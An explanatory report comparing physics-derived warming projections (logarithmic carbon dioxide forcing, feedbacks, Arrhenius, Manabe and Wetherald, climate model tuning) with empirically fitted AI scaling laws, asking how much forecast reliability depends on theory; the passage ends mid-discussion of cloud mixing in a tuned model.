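# Physics-Based Warming Projections and Fitted AI Scaling Laws: How Much Does Forecasting Depend on Theory?

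## What are the two kinds of forecast?

A warming projection estimates how much the Earth's surface will warm if people add a given amount of carbon dioxide to the air. Climate scientists begin with the physics of radiation, which explains how carbon dioxide absorbs heat that the planet would otherwise lose to space. An AI scaling forecast estimates how well a language model (a program that learns to predict text) will perform if a developer trains it with a given amount of data and computing power. Researchers begin by training models of several sizes and measuring each model's errors, then draw a curve through the measurements.

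In the climate forecast, each doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air adds a roughly fixed amount of warming. In the AI forecast, multiplying training resources by a given factor, such as ten, cuts the error that more training can remove by a roughly fixed fraction. Physics explains the climate rule, while researchers found the AI rule by looking at data. This report examines how much that difference matters for the reliability of the forecasts.

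### Doublings and degrees

The central number in the climate rule is the equilibrium climate sensitivity. It is the change in surface temperature, once the climate has reached a steady state, after carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial level. This definition comes from *AR6 SYR Annex I*, the glossary of the 2023 synthesis report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments.

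Before industrialization, the air held about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide. If each doubling eventually adds 3 °C, a round figure used here only for the arithmetic, then going from 280 to 560 would add 3 °C. Going from 560 to 1,120 would add another 3 °C, although it takes twice as much extra gas.

A relationship like this is logarithmic. The logarithm of a number is the count of how many times you must multiply by some base to reach it. With base 2, the logarithm of 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the logarithm of 16 is 4. In-between values work too: the logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.58. So a rise of one half, from 280 to 420 parts per million, brings 58% of the warming of a full doubling, or about 1.8 °C on the round figure. As a formula:

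warming = (climate sensitivity) × log₂(new concentration ÷ old concentration)

The pH scale for acidity is a more familiar case. A drop of one unit means ten times the concentration of hydrogen ions, according to *AR6 WGI Annex VII*, the glossary of the IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science.

The climate rule is approximate because clouds, ice and water vapour all respond to warming, and their response may change as the planet gets hotter.

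### Tokens, loss and compute

The AI rule concerns language models, which process text in tokens. These are words or pieces of words; "unhappiness" might become "un", "happi" and "ness". In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, the model predicts the next token over billions or trillions of tokens. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability it gives to the tokens that actually came next.

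Loss is the average error in these predictions, and lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. Complete confidence in the correct token gives a loss of zero, while a probability of 1/2 gives 0.69, 1/4 gives 1.39 and 1/8 gives 2.08. The average of the last three losses is 1.39, the same loss a model would get by always giving equal probability to four candidates, one of them correct. The published figure averages over many tokens, so it can fall smoothly even where the losses on individual tokens do not, which is the subject of *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026).

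Some loss, which researchers call the irreducible loss, remains however large the model grows. For example, after the words "my telephone number is", no amount of training on other people's text will reveal the next digit. Scaling forecasts are about the rest of the loss, which is reducible.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, in units called FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate, which both *Universal scaling law* (2026) and Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, use, is six operations per parameter per token:

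compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with one billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 800,000 times as much. In this report, "compute" always means the number of operations, not the chips.

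### Power laws

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Suppose the output is 100 when the input is 1, and halves every time the input quadruples. The output is then 50 when the input is 4, 25 when it is 16, and 12.5 when it is 64. The formula is output = 100 × input^(−0.5), where −0.5 is the exponent. The closer the exponent is to zero, the more slowly the output falls.

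*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic scaling law in this form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is compute (or model size, or amount of data), and L∞ is the irreducible loss. The coefficient A sets how large the reducible part is, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as C grows. If you subtract L∞ and plot the remaining loss against C on logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line with slope −α. The line can bend where conditions change, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

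Real exponents are small. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the values that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 in the measurements that made scaling laws famous: 0.076 for the number of parameters, 0.095 for the amount of data and 0.050 for compute. An exponent of 0.050 means that ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. (Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss, with no irreducible part. In later formulas that include one, only the reducible part shrinks in this way.)

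| Number of steps | Warming, if each step doubles carbon dioxide and adds 3 °C | Loss, if each step is ten times the compute and the start is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 °C | 100 |
| 1 | 3 °C | 89 |
| 2 | 6 °C | 79 |
| 3 | 9 °C | 71 |

In both columns the input is multiplied at each step, so each step takes far more carbon dioxide or compute than the one before. Each step adds the same amount of warming, whereas loss falls by the same proportion each time, so the reductions shrink from 11 points to 10 and then 8.

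### Deriving, fitting, extrapolating, projecting

A first-principles derivation calculates a quantity from known basic rules and separately measured inputs, without fitting it to the outcome being forecast. For example, someone who knows the laws of motion and has measured the strength of gravity with a pendulum can calculate, without dropping a stone, that it will take about two seconds to fall 20 metres.

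A fitted law is a formula with constants chosen to match past observations of the thing being forecast. Someone who knows no physics can drop stones from 1.25 metres and 5 metres, time them at half a second and one second, and notice that quadrupling the height doubles the time. That is a power law with an exponent of 0.5, and it also predicts two seconds for a drop of 20 metres. AI researchers forecast with fitted laws. In *Universal scaling law*, for instance, the constants of the standard formula are to come from "multiple small-scale runs".

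Extrapolation means using a model or formula outside the conditions in which anyone has tested it. For a fall of 2,000 metres, the derivation and the fitted law both give about 20 seconds. Both times are too short because neither formula includes air resistance, which slows the stone over that distance. In AI, extrapolation is the main reason for having scaling laws. Developers fit the curve to small, cheap models to predict the loss of a large one before they pay for it.

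A projection is a forecast that holds only if its stated assumptions come true. The IPCC distinguishes projections from predictions because projections depend on assumptions about, for example, future economies and technologies "that may or may not be realised". "If emissions follow this path, warming will reach that level" is a projection, and it does not predict which path the world will take.

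AI forecasts have the same conditional form, though people often leave out the "if". Bengio and colleagues report that the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and that if this continued until 2030, developers could train with roughly 3,000 times as much as today. They also cite forecasts of 125-fold growth by 2030 without hard limits in energy, chips or data. Under the 2020 power law, loss falls by about 33% with 3,000 times the compute and by about 21% with 125 times. These results differ only because the assumptions about compute differ. A projection can therefore miss because the inputs turned out differently or because the rule connecting inputs to outcome was wrong, and only the second kind of miss is evidence against the rule.

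### Why anyone compares them

Both kinds of forecast reach people who make large decisions. The IPCC writes for governments. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper on the most capable AI models, includes an appendix on scaling laws on the grounds that they shape both the regulatory problem and the available options. Bengio and colleagues write that developers and investors use scaling laws to guide major investments.

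The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) describes scaling laws as "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". It adds that researchers inferred the laws from observed behaviour, and that they may break down at levels of compute or data beyond current experience. The 2025 edition likewise said that the laws came from observation and not from inviolable principles. The 2026 edition also reports that the relationship has held across a millionfold range of model sizes, and takes this as a sign that the laws reflect something fundamental about how neural networks learn.

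They also caution that the laws predict loss, a technical measure, and that a lower loss does not guarantee a more useful product. Their example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical improvements were in line with scaling laws.

Climate science is a natural comparison because it seems to have the broadly applicable theory that AI lacks. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that theories in the natural sciences generally hold far outside the domains where scientists first worked them out. For example, the gravity that acts on the Earth's surface also keeps the Moon in orbit. Most predictions about deep learning, the method behind current AI, work only in settings close to those already studied. Nguyen counts scaling laws among the few exceptions because researchers can use them to extrapolate beyond the largest existing models.

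*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open research problems, suggests that "fits" would in some cases be a more precise term than "laws" for scaling laws. When the survey appeared, researchers had no robust explanation of why scaling works.

### Where "physics versus curve fitting" goes wrong

Warming projections and AI forecasts both mix derivation from theory with fitting to data, though as a first approximation it is fair to describe warming projections as physics and AI forecasts as curve fitting.

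Climate models contain parameterizations, simplified formulas that stand in for processes too small for the model to resolve, such as cloud formation. A model that divides the atmosphere into boxes many kilometres wide cannot follow a single cloud, so modellers relate the average effect of clouds in a box to quantities the model does calculate, such as temperature and humidity. They set some of the constants in these formulas to fit observations. A temperature projection for 2100 therefore depends on the physics of radiation as well as on these choices.

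AI scaling laws now have some theory behind them. Zhao and Ren propose three mechanisms behind the exponents, one of which ties the data exponent to how rare the features of the training data are. Other theorists study hypothetical networks of infinite width, which behave much more simply. Nguyen notes that researchers can already use this work to predict how some training settings should change as a model grows.

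In one respect, AI is easier for a theorist than climate. A physicist's equations may not match the real atmosphere, but a neural network is software, as Nguyen points out, so mathematics and code specify it completely. However, the mathematics involves up to trillions of parameters and real text, which is far too messy for the assumptions that proofs usually need.

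## How does physics get from carbon dioxide to a temperature?

A physicist can estimate the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide with a few equations. The first treats the Earth as a single warm object in sunlight and does not include carbon dioxide.

### Sunlight in, heat out

All objects give off radiation, and hotter objects give off more. For a perfect emitter, the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the amount:

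heat radiated per square metre = σ × T⁴

T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273), and σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴. The radiation is proportional to the fourth power of T, so a 1% rise in temperature increases it by about 4%.

Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere with a power of about 1,361 watts per square metre. The Earth intercepts it like a flat disc but has the area of a sphere, which is four times as large, so the average over the whole planet is about 340. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect some 30% of this, and the Earth absorbs the remaining 238. At a steady temperature, the planet must lose as much heat as it gains:

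σ × T⁴ = 238, so T ≈ 255 K, or −18 °C

Earth's actual surface temperature averages about 288 K, or 15 °C. A surface that warm radiates 390 watts per square metre, but if the planet is in balance, only about 238 escape to space. The atmosphere accounts for the gap. Nitrogen and oxygen, which make up nearly all of the air, let heat radiation through. Water vapour, carbon dioxide and clouds absorb much of it and radiate heat themselves, some of it back towards the surface.

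The calculation that gives 255 K uses a measured value for the planet's reflectivity but no thermometer records. Clouds and ice can change that reflectivity as the climate warms.

### A higher exit for heat

Heat can escape to space only from a height where the air above contains too little absorbing gas to stop it. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, air cools with height by about 6.5 °C per kilometre. The surface is 33 degrees warmer than the 255 K result, so heat escapes from an average height of roughly 5 kilometres.

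Adding carbon dioxide raises the height from which heat escapes to space. As Wordsworth, Seeley and Shine (2024) describe in *Fermi Resonance and the Quantum Mechanical Basis of Global Warming*, the air there is thinner and colder, so it radiates less. The planet absorbs as much sunlight as before but loses less heat. Radiative forcing is the size of this imbalance, in watts per square metre, before the surface has warmed in response. The surface and the air then warm until the planet again loses as much energy as it absorbs.

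If the air keeps cooling by 6.5 °C per kilometre, a rise of 180 metres in the average exit height eventually warms the surface by about 1.2 °C. Calculating that rise from a given amount of carbon dioxide is harder, because the gas absorbs some wavelengths very strongly and others hardly at all. Each wavelength therefore has its own exit height, and a single average hides the feature that makes the forcing logarithmic.

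### Why each doubling counts the same

Physicists label heat radiation by its wavenumber, the number of waves that fit into a centimetre. Most of carbon dioxide's effect comes from an absorption band centred on 667 per centimetre, a wavelength of 15 micrometres, near the peak of the Earth's own radiation. Romps, Seeley and Edman (2022) point out in *Why the Forcing from Carbon Dioxide Scales as the Logarithm of Its Concentration* that a single metre of air at ground level is virtually opaque at the centre of the band. The carbon dioxide in the whole atmosphere lets nearly all the radiation through at the band's edges.

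Between centre and edge, absorption falls off roughly exponentially, meaning that each step of a given size divides it by the same factor. Jeevanjee, Seeley and colleagues (2021), in *An Analytical Model for Spatially Varying Clear-Sky CO2 Forcing*, write this as

k(ν) = k₀ × exp(−|ν − ν₀| ÷ l)

where k is the strength of absorption at wavenumber ν, k₀ is its strength at the centre ν₀, and l is 10.2 per centimetre. Moving 10.2 per centimetre away from the centre divides the absorption by about 2.7.

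How much heat carbon dioxide blocks at a given wavenumber depends on the amount of gas multiplied by k. If the amount doubles, the gas blocks as much heat at each wavenumber as it previously did where k was twice as large. Because k falls exponentially away from the centre of the band, it halves over a fixed distance of l × ln 2, or about 7 per centimetre (ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is 0.693). Each doubling therefore widens the opaque part of the band by about 7 per centimetre on each side, whatever the starting concentration.

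That explains the logarithm. To get watts, one has to know what the widening does to the outgoing heat. At the newly blocked edges, radiation that used to leave from the warm ground no longer does. Near the centre, more radiation leaves from the stratosphere, the cold layer above the troposphere. The sloping sides of the band in between move outward without changing shape, so the troposphere's contribution stays the same. Jeevanjee and colleagues conclude that the net effect is a swap of surface emission for stratospheric emission:

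forcing = 2l × ln(new concentration ÷ old concentration) × (surface emission − stratospheric emission)

Romps and colleagues use a surface at 289 K and a stratosphere at 205 K. Planck's law, which gives the radiation at each wavelength, puts emission at the centre of the band at about 0.42 watts per square metre per unit of wavenumber for the surface and 0.10 for the stratosphere. Their fit to the band has a gentler slope than Jeevanjee's, so a doubling of carbon dioxide widens the band by about 17 per centimetre in total. Multiplying this widening by the difference in emission, about 0.31, gives a little over 5 watts per square metre for dry air without clouds.

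Some textbooks and papers say the logarithm arises because the exit height of every wavelength climbs through steadily cooling air, whatever the shape of the band. This explanation fails for carbon dioxide because steady cooling is neither necessary nor sufficient. Romps and colleagues tested it with two imaginary atmospheres. In one, the air is equally cold at every height above a warm surface, and the forcing is still logarithmic. In the other, the troposphere cools normally with height but the stratosphere is as warm as the ground, and the forcing from a doubling is zero in their simple model.

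The rule holds approximately from 4 to 4,096 parts per million, a span of ten doublings. Over that range, their simple model of a realistic atmosphere gives between 4 and 5 watts per square metre for every doubling. The largest value is about 1.25 times the smallest, whereas if forcing grew in proportion to the gas, the last doubling would add 512 times as much as the first. Beyond 4,096 parts per million, the rule breaks down because weaker absorption bands begin to matter.

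Even inside that range, the rule is approximate, because extra carbon dioxide also cools the stratosphere. This widens the temperature contrast with the surface, so the next doubling has a stronger effect. Using climate-model simulations, He, Kramer and colleagues (2022), in *State-dependence of CO2 Forcing and its Implications for Climate Sensitivity*, found that the immediate forcing per doubling rises by about 25% each time carbon dioxide doubles. They estimate that it is already about 10% higher than in the mid-19th century. The simple formula in the first section leaves out this effect because it assumes a fixed warming per doubling.

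### A coincidence in the molecule

The exponential slope used so far comes from a measured spectrum. Wordsworth and colleagues set out to derive it from the properties of the carbon dioxide molecule.

Carbon dioxide is a carbon atom with an oxygen atom on either side, in a straight line. The molecule can bend back and forth about 20 trillion times a second, a frequency that corresponds to the wavenumber at the centre of the band, 667 per centimetre. When Wordsworth and colleagues calculated the absorption from the basic bending transition and the molecule's rotation, their result matched the centre of the band fairly well but lacked the sides.

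The sides exist because of a second vibration, in which both oxygen atoms move outward and inward together about 40 trillion times a second. This is almost exactly twice the bending frequency, apparently by chance. Two vibrations matched like this exchange energy, much as two similar pendulums hanging from the same string do. This effect, called Fermi resonance, splits what would have been a shared energy level into two levels about 102 per centimetre apart, so the molecule can absorb at about 51 per centimetre on either side of the centre.

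Only a molecule that is already bending can absorb there, and few are. At 288 K, a bending state holds about 4% as many molecules as the unexcited state. Absorption another 51 per centimetre out requires two units of bending, and so a state with about 4% of that 4%. Equal steps outward bring equal factors downward, which is what an exponential slope is. In symbols:

l = (half the splitting) × kT ÷ (hν₂)

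Here h is Planck's constant, ν₂ is the bending frequency, and k is Boltzmann's constant, not the absorption strength. At 250 K the formula gives 13.3 per centimetre. A fit to the full measured spectrum gives 12.5.

The final forcing is less accurate. Wordsworth and colleagues get 5.1 watts per square metre for a doubling of carbon dioxide, almost 40% more than the 3.7 from detailed calculations. They attribute the excess to their simplified atmosphere, and the close match on the slope supports that explanation. The calculation is also not purely theoretical, because physicists first worked out the strength of the coupling between the two vibrations from the spectrum of carbon dioxide itself. Wordsworth and colleagues describe the result as "mostly first-principles reasoning", which seems right. Nobody adjusts any number in the calculation to match the Earth's past warming.

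### From watts to degrees

For the real atmosphere, climate scientists use a compact formula:

forcing = 5.35 × ln(new concentration ÷ old concentration)

The coefficient of 5.35 comes from computer calculations that use tabulated laboratory measurements of carbon dioxide to follow radiation through the atmosphere. Wordsworth and colleagues put its accuracy at around 10%. The calculations include clouds, which already block some of the heat that added carbon dioxide would stop. Clouds reduce the average forcing by 20–25%, according to Jeevanjee, Seeley and colleagues. The coefficient also allows for the cooling of the stratosphere, which happens well before the surface finishes warming.

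Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 5.35 × 0.693, or 3.7 watts per square metre. The rise from 280 to 420 parts per million produces about 2.2 watts per square metre.

How much must the Earth warm to get rid of an extra 3.7 watts? Suppose that the surface and the troposphere warm evenly and nothing else changes. The extra heat that the planet then radiates for each degree is the Planck response. A rough value follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law, because the slope of σT⁴ is 4σT³, which at 255 K is 3.8 watts per square metre per degree. Calculations that treat each wavelength separately give a lower value of about 3.2. So:

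3.7 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 1.2 °C

This estimate has been stable for a long time. The IPCC's 2001 report, quoted in Climate Audit's blog post *More on the Logarithmic Formula* (2008), rounded the forcing up to 4 watts per square metre and also arrived at 1.2 °C, "with everything else remaining the same".

### Water vapour and the other feedbacks

Warmer air can hold more water vapour, about 7% more for each degree, and water vapour is itself a greenhouse gas. If the air takes up that extra vapour, it traps more heat and the planet warms further. This water-vapour feedback is the largest of several responses that change the original 1.2 °C of warming.

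A feedback acts on its own results. Suppose that the feedbacks together return a fraction f of any warming as further warming. The first 1.2 °C then brings another 1.2 × f, which brings 1.2 × f², and so on. As long as f is below 1, the series adds up to a finite total:

warming = 1.2 °C ÷ (1 − f)

Climate scientists usually write the same relationship in watts. They start with the Planck response and subtract the heat that each feedback holds back per degree of warming:

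warming = forcing ÷ (Planck response − sum of feedbacks)

The IPCC's 2021 assessment gives a central value for each term. The table applies these values one after another to a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre, leaving out a tiny term for vegetation and atmospheric chemistry.

| Process | Change in heat loss per °C of warming (watts per square metre) | Warming from a doubling, with this process and those above it |
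|---|---|---|
| Planck response | +3.22 | 1.2 °C |
| Water vapour, combined with changes in how air cools with height | −1.30 | 1.9 °C |
| Less snow and ice to reflect sunlight | −0.35 | 2.4 °C |
| Clouds | −0.42 | 3.2 °C |

The second row combines the extra heat that water vapour traps with an effect that partly offsets it. In a warmer climate, rising moist air releases more heat high up, so the upper troposphere warms more than the ground and radiates more to space.

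The jumps in the last column depend on the order of the rows, because each feedback amplifies the warming from the others. Clouds would add much less if they came second. For the same reason, an error in one feedback matters more when the total feedback is already high. Raising f from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.6 °C of warming, and raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 adds another 1.0 °C. The IPCC's overall best estimate is 3 °C, with a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about clouds.

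The water-vapour term can be estimated from physics without a climate model. The estimate assumes that relative humidity, the amount of vapour in the air as a share of the most it could hold, stays constant as the planet warms. At the wavelengths that water vapour absorbs strongly, heat then still escapes from air at about the same temperature, but higher up. Extra heat can therefore escape mainly through a "window" of wavelengths that water vapour barely absorbs. Wordsworth and colleagues calculate that an extra 2.3 watts per square metre escape through this window per degree of warming. The first two rows of the table combine to give 1.9, so the estimate is roughly right.

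They divide their own forcing of 5.1 by this 2.3 and get a warming of 2.2 °C, which they call reasonably close to the results of far more complicated models. The closeness is partly luck, because the same method would give 1.6 °C with the standard forcing of 3.7.

For the remaining feedbacks, scientists mostly rely on simulations and observations. Cai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits*, object that researchers generally obtain the terms of the standard formula, apart from the Planck response, by observing how a model or the real climate responded, which makes those terms diagnostic rather than predictive. They propose calculating climate sensitivity from the average state of the atmosphere between 1980 and 2000, and get 3.02 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

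There are two reasons for caution about that number. Their method follows heat between 37 layers of air and ground in detail, but for the combined effect of everything other than temperature, it relies on a ratio between downward heat radiation and absorbed sunlight in the present climate. It assumes that this ratio also describes how vapour and clouds will respond to future warming. Their results also imply a forcing of only about 2.6 watts per square metre for a doubling of carbon dioxide, so one cannot simply put their sensitivity into the standard calculation. With a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre, that sensitivity would give more than 4 °C.

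### Arrhenius and the moonlight

The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius was the first to complete a calculation of this kind for the whole Earth, which he did by hand in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air* (1896). He wanted to know whether changes in carbon dioxide, then known as carbonic acid, could explain the ice ages.

Arrhenius needed to know how strongly carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb the heat given off by an object at 15 °C. No one had done the experiment, and he could not afford the equipment, so he used measurements of moonlight by the American astronomer Samuel Langley, who had spread the Moon's heat into a spectrum with a prism of rock salt. When the Moon is low, its rays cross more air, and so more carbon dioxide, than when it is high. Comparing measurements taken with the Moon at different heights, on damp and dry nights, should therefore show how much each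 gas absorbs.

Langley's data were poor. His 24 series of observations often showed more heat arriving through more gas, when more gas should have absorbed more heat. Arrhenius sorted the observations into groups, corrected for drifts over time, and fitted absorption coefficients for 21 sets of rays by least squares, a standard method for finding the values that best match scattered data. In three cases the fit implied that a gas strengthened the rays passing through it, so he set those coefficients to zero.

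Arrhenius next wrote down a heat balance for the ground and the air, using the same fourth-power law as above. To allow for water vapour, he gathered about 780 humidity readings from around the world and assumed that relative humidity would stay constant. For each season and each ten-degree band of latitude, he calculated the warming from extra carbon dioxide, raised the water vapour to match, and calculated the warming again, so his estimate included the water-vapour feedback. He assumed that cloud cover and the heat carried by winds and ocean currents would not change.

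In Arrhenius's table of results, the warming from doubled carbon dioxide ranges from 4.95 °C near the equator to 6.05 °C in the far north. He also noticed the logarithmic pattern, writing that temperature rises by nearly equal steps when carbon dioxide rises by equal factors, a rule that "naturally holds good only in the part investigated". His figures follow it loosely. Just north of the equator, the warming for 1.5, 2 and 3 times the carbon dioxide works out to 5.4, 4.95 and 4.6 °C per doubling.

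His estimate of five to six degrees is at or beyond the top of the modern range. The only feedback he included from the table above was water vapour, and modern values with that feedback alone give about 1.9 °C, so a like-for-like comparison puts him further off.

Much of the trouble came from Arrhenius's absorption data. At a wavelength of 8.7 micrometres, his coefficient implies that the carbon dioxide in one vertical passage through the atmosphere absorbs 58% of the radiation, but Knut Ångström's laboratory measurements had found no noticeable absorption there. Arrhenius conceded that he might have overestimated carbon dioxide's absorption and underestimated water vapour's in this part of the spectrum. His method relied on moonlight, which passes through more of both gases when the Moon is low, so their effects are hard to separate. He had no laboratory measurements to compare with at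 wavelengths beyond 9.5 micrometres, which include carbon dioxide's main band.

Arrhenius also had to extrapolate, because Langley's observations covered only about a twofold range in the amount of carbon dioxide along the ray's path. He warned that his extrapolated results, those for more than 1.5 times the carbon dioxide concentration of his time, were "without doubt" somewhat too high.

The first warming estimate applied sound principles to a badly measured input. It was right about the direction, the roughly logarithmic form and the role of water vapour, but the size was wrong by a factor of two or three. Better spectroscopy could correct the size without changing the theory.

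### A single column of air

Better spectroscopy alone did not produce a reliable temperature estimate. In 1963 the German meteorologist Fritz Möller balanced the heat gained and lost at the ground, allowing water vapour to increase, and found that small changes in his assumptions greatly changed the answer. Mitchell recounts in *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science* that this led Möller to call the whole carbon dioxide theory of climate "very questionable".

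Möller had left out convection, the rising of warm air. If the ground gets warmer than the air just above it, rising air and evaporation quickly carry the excess heat away. According to *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium* (Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy, 2022), a review of this history, one degree of difference between ground and air changes these flows about ten times as much as one degree of general warming changes the heat loss to space. The ground and the troposphere therefore warm together, and the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere sets their temperature. A calculation based only on the energy balance at the ground, with convection held fixed, gives the wrong warming.

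Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald built this into a model of a single vertical column of air representing the global average. The program uses laboratory data for water vapour, carbon dioxide and ozone to calculate how much heat each layer gains and loses by radiation, then adjusts the temperatures slightly. Wherever the temperature would fall by more than 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, the program moves heat upward to bring the drop back to that limit. It repeats these steps until the column loses as much heat to space as it absorbs from the Sun. Comparing a run with normal carbon dioxide to one with doubled carbon dioxide gives the warming.

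*Thermal Equilibrium of the Atmosphere with a Given Distribution of Relative Humidity* (Manabe and Wetherald, 1967) calculated the surface warming from doubling carbon dioxide from 300 to 600 parts per million under two assumptions. With the amount of water vapour in the air fixed, the surface warmed by about 1.3 °C, close to the 1.2 °C from the simple division above. With relative humidity fixed, so that vapour increases as the air warms, it warmed by about 2.4 °C. The added water vapour nearly doubled the warming, which corresponds to an f of about 0.46 in the feedback formula, compared with about 0.40 for the first feedback row in the table.

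The result therefore depends on the humidity assumption. Manabe and Wetherald supported it with the observation that relative humidity changes only modestly between summer and winter, although temperatures and winds change a great deal. Another argument is that if the amount of vapour stayed fixed while the planet cooled, some air would end up with more vapour than it can hold, which makes no physical sense. This does not strictly prove that vapour increases with warming, but it would be odd for the behaviour to change exactly at the present climate. According to Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy, later work has supported the assumption, including several generations of global models and studies of how the air responded to the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991.

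The model also showed the stratosphere cooling while the lower air warmed, a pattern that satellites and weather instruments later recorded. It deserves less credit for matching modern estimates of climate sensitivity. For a cloudless sky, the 1967 model gave almost 3 °C, today's central value, but Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy point out that errors cancelled. Leaving out the extra warming from changes in clouds and from shrinking snow and ice lowered the estimate, while mistakes in the radiation data, which Manabe later corrected, raised it.

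### What the laboratory supplies

The properties of carbon dioxide used in the calculation come from laboratory measurements. Spectroscopists have measured the position, strength and width of about 100,000 of the gas's absorption lines in and around the main band. Wordsworth and colleagues reproduce the band's general shape with 750 lines calculated from the masses of the atoms, the length and stiffness of the bonds, and a few other constants. These values do not depend on the Earth's climate.

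The second group of inputs consists of measurements of the strength of sunlight, the share of it that the Earth reflects, and the air temperature at each height. These measurements describe today's climate, so using them for a warmer one requires some idea of how they will change.

That is where the assumptions come in:

- Relative humidity stays roughly constant.
- The ground and the troposphere warm together.
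- In the simplest versions, air goes on cooling by the same amount per kilometre, and clouds stay as they are.

Scientists have reasons and evidence for the first two, but neither follows from the properties of carbon dioxide, and the second has known exceptions. In polar winters, for instance, cold air settles near the ground and convection nearly stops, so the surface can warm or cool without a similar change in the air above.

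A model that gets the state of the atmosphere wrong can get even the forcing wrong. For almost three decades, climate models have disagreed about the immediate forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, with values from roughly 3.3 to 4.7 watts per square metre. When He and colleagues ran the temperatures and humidities from many models through a single radiation program, most of the disagreement remained, so differences in how the models treat the gas's absorption can't explain most of it. It came chiefly from the models' different stratospheric temperatures. Observers can measure those temperatures to within about 1 °C, an uncertainty that would change the forcing from a quadrupling of carbon dioxide by only about 0.1 watts per square metre.

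## How much of a warming projection is fitted or judged?

Carbon dioxide mixes almost evenly through the air, so a model can describe it with one number, its concentration. But clouds vary from place to place and hour to hour, and they both reflect sunlight and trap heat. *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) cites cloud physicist George Matheou, who says that a 2 or 3% error in a simulation's global cloud cover can change its projected warming by several degrees.

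### Clouds are too small for the grid

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes and applies the equations of fluid motion to each. In 2022 the US Department of Energy set out to run a new model with boxes 3 kilometres wide on Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer. Low clouds can be only metres across, so even this model could not simulate them directly.

Faster computers will not close the gap soon. Halving the boxes in every direction makes eight times as many and requires time steps half as long, so the computation grows about sixteenfold. Nine halvings would shrink the boxes to about 6 metres and multiply the computation by about 70 billion. Tapio Schneider, a climate physicist at the California Institute of Technology, gives a similar figure in Quanta Magazine of about 100 billion times the computing power now available.

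Modellers therefore rely on parameterizations, formulas that estimate the average effect of the clouds in a box. These formulas contain constants that modellers cannot look up, such as the rate at which rising air in a small cumulus cloud mixes with the drier air around it. Real clouds mix at many different rates, but the model needs one number that works on average.

Physicists can simulate a few clouds in detail over a small area and a short time, a method they call large-eddy simulation. Until recently they had only a few dozen good simulations of this kind. Researchers at Google have now produced more than 8,000, covering 500 locations in the Pacific in all four seasons, and Schneider's group has used them to set the cloud constants in its own global model. Those constants are still fitted, but to detailed cloud physics and not to the temperature record. (Other groups train neural networks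 on weather data and mostly do without the fluid equations.)

### Tuning a model from 7 °C to 3 °C

Tuning means adjusting a model's constants until its behaviour agrees with chosen observations. Modellers tune mainly to keep the simulated Earth at a realistic average temperature, because an untuned model drifts away from the real climate. They can also tune towards the warming measured since the 19th century, and one group has described in detail how it did so.

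In October 2013, modellers at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg finished a new version of their atmosphere model that corrected several programming errors. They soon found that it had a climate sensitivity of about 7 °C, twice that of the old version. As the simulated climate warmed, low clouds over the tropical oceans quickly disappeared, which let in more sunlight. The old version had already warmed more than the real Earth during the 20th century, so the new one was bound to do worse. *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) reports that the group decided to bring the sensitivity down to about 3 °C. The group discussed rejecting anything above 4 °C, and would probably have rejected anything below 2 °C.

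Measuring a model's sensitivity in full takes weeks or months, because the simulated ocean responds slowly. The modellers needed an answer overnight, so they ran the atmosphere alone for ten years, once with observed sea temperatures and once with the whole sea surface 4 °C warmer. The extra heat that the warmer planet lost to space, divided by the warming, gave the overall strength of the feedbacks. They then scaled from the old version:

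new sensitivity ≈ 3.5 °C × (heat loss per degree in the old version ÷ heat loss per degree in the new version)

The new version lost about half as much extra heat per degree, which gives 7 °C.

Of the constants, the mixing rate in small cumulus clouds had by far the largest effect. With little mixing, rising moist air climbs high and loses much of its water as rain. The air between about 1 and 3 kilometres stays dry, and nearly all the low cloud sits in the lowest kilometre. Warming strengthens the upward transport of moisture, so that lowest layer dries out and its clouds disappear. With more mixing, the rising air leaves moisture behind higher up, and clouds form there as well. Warming then removes clouds below and adds clouds above, and the two changes nearly cancel.

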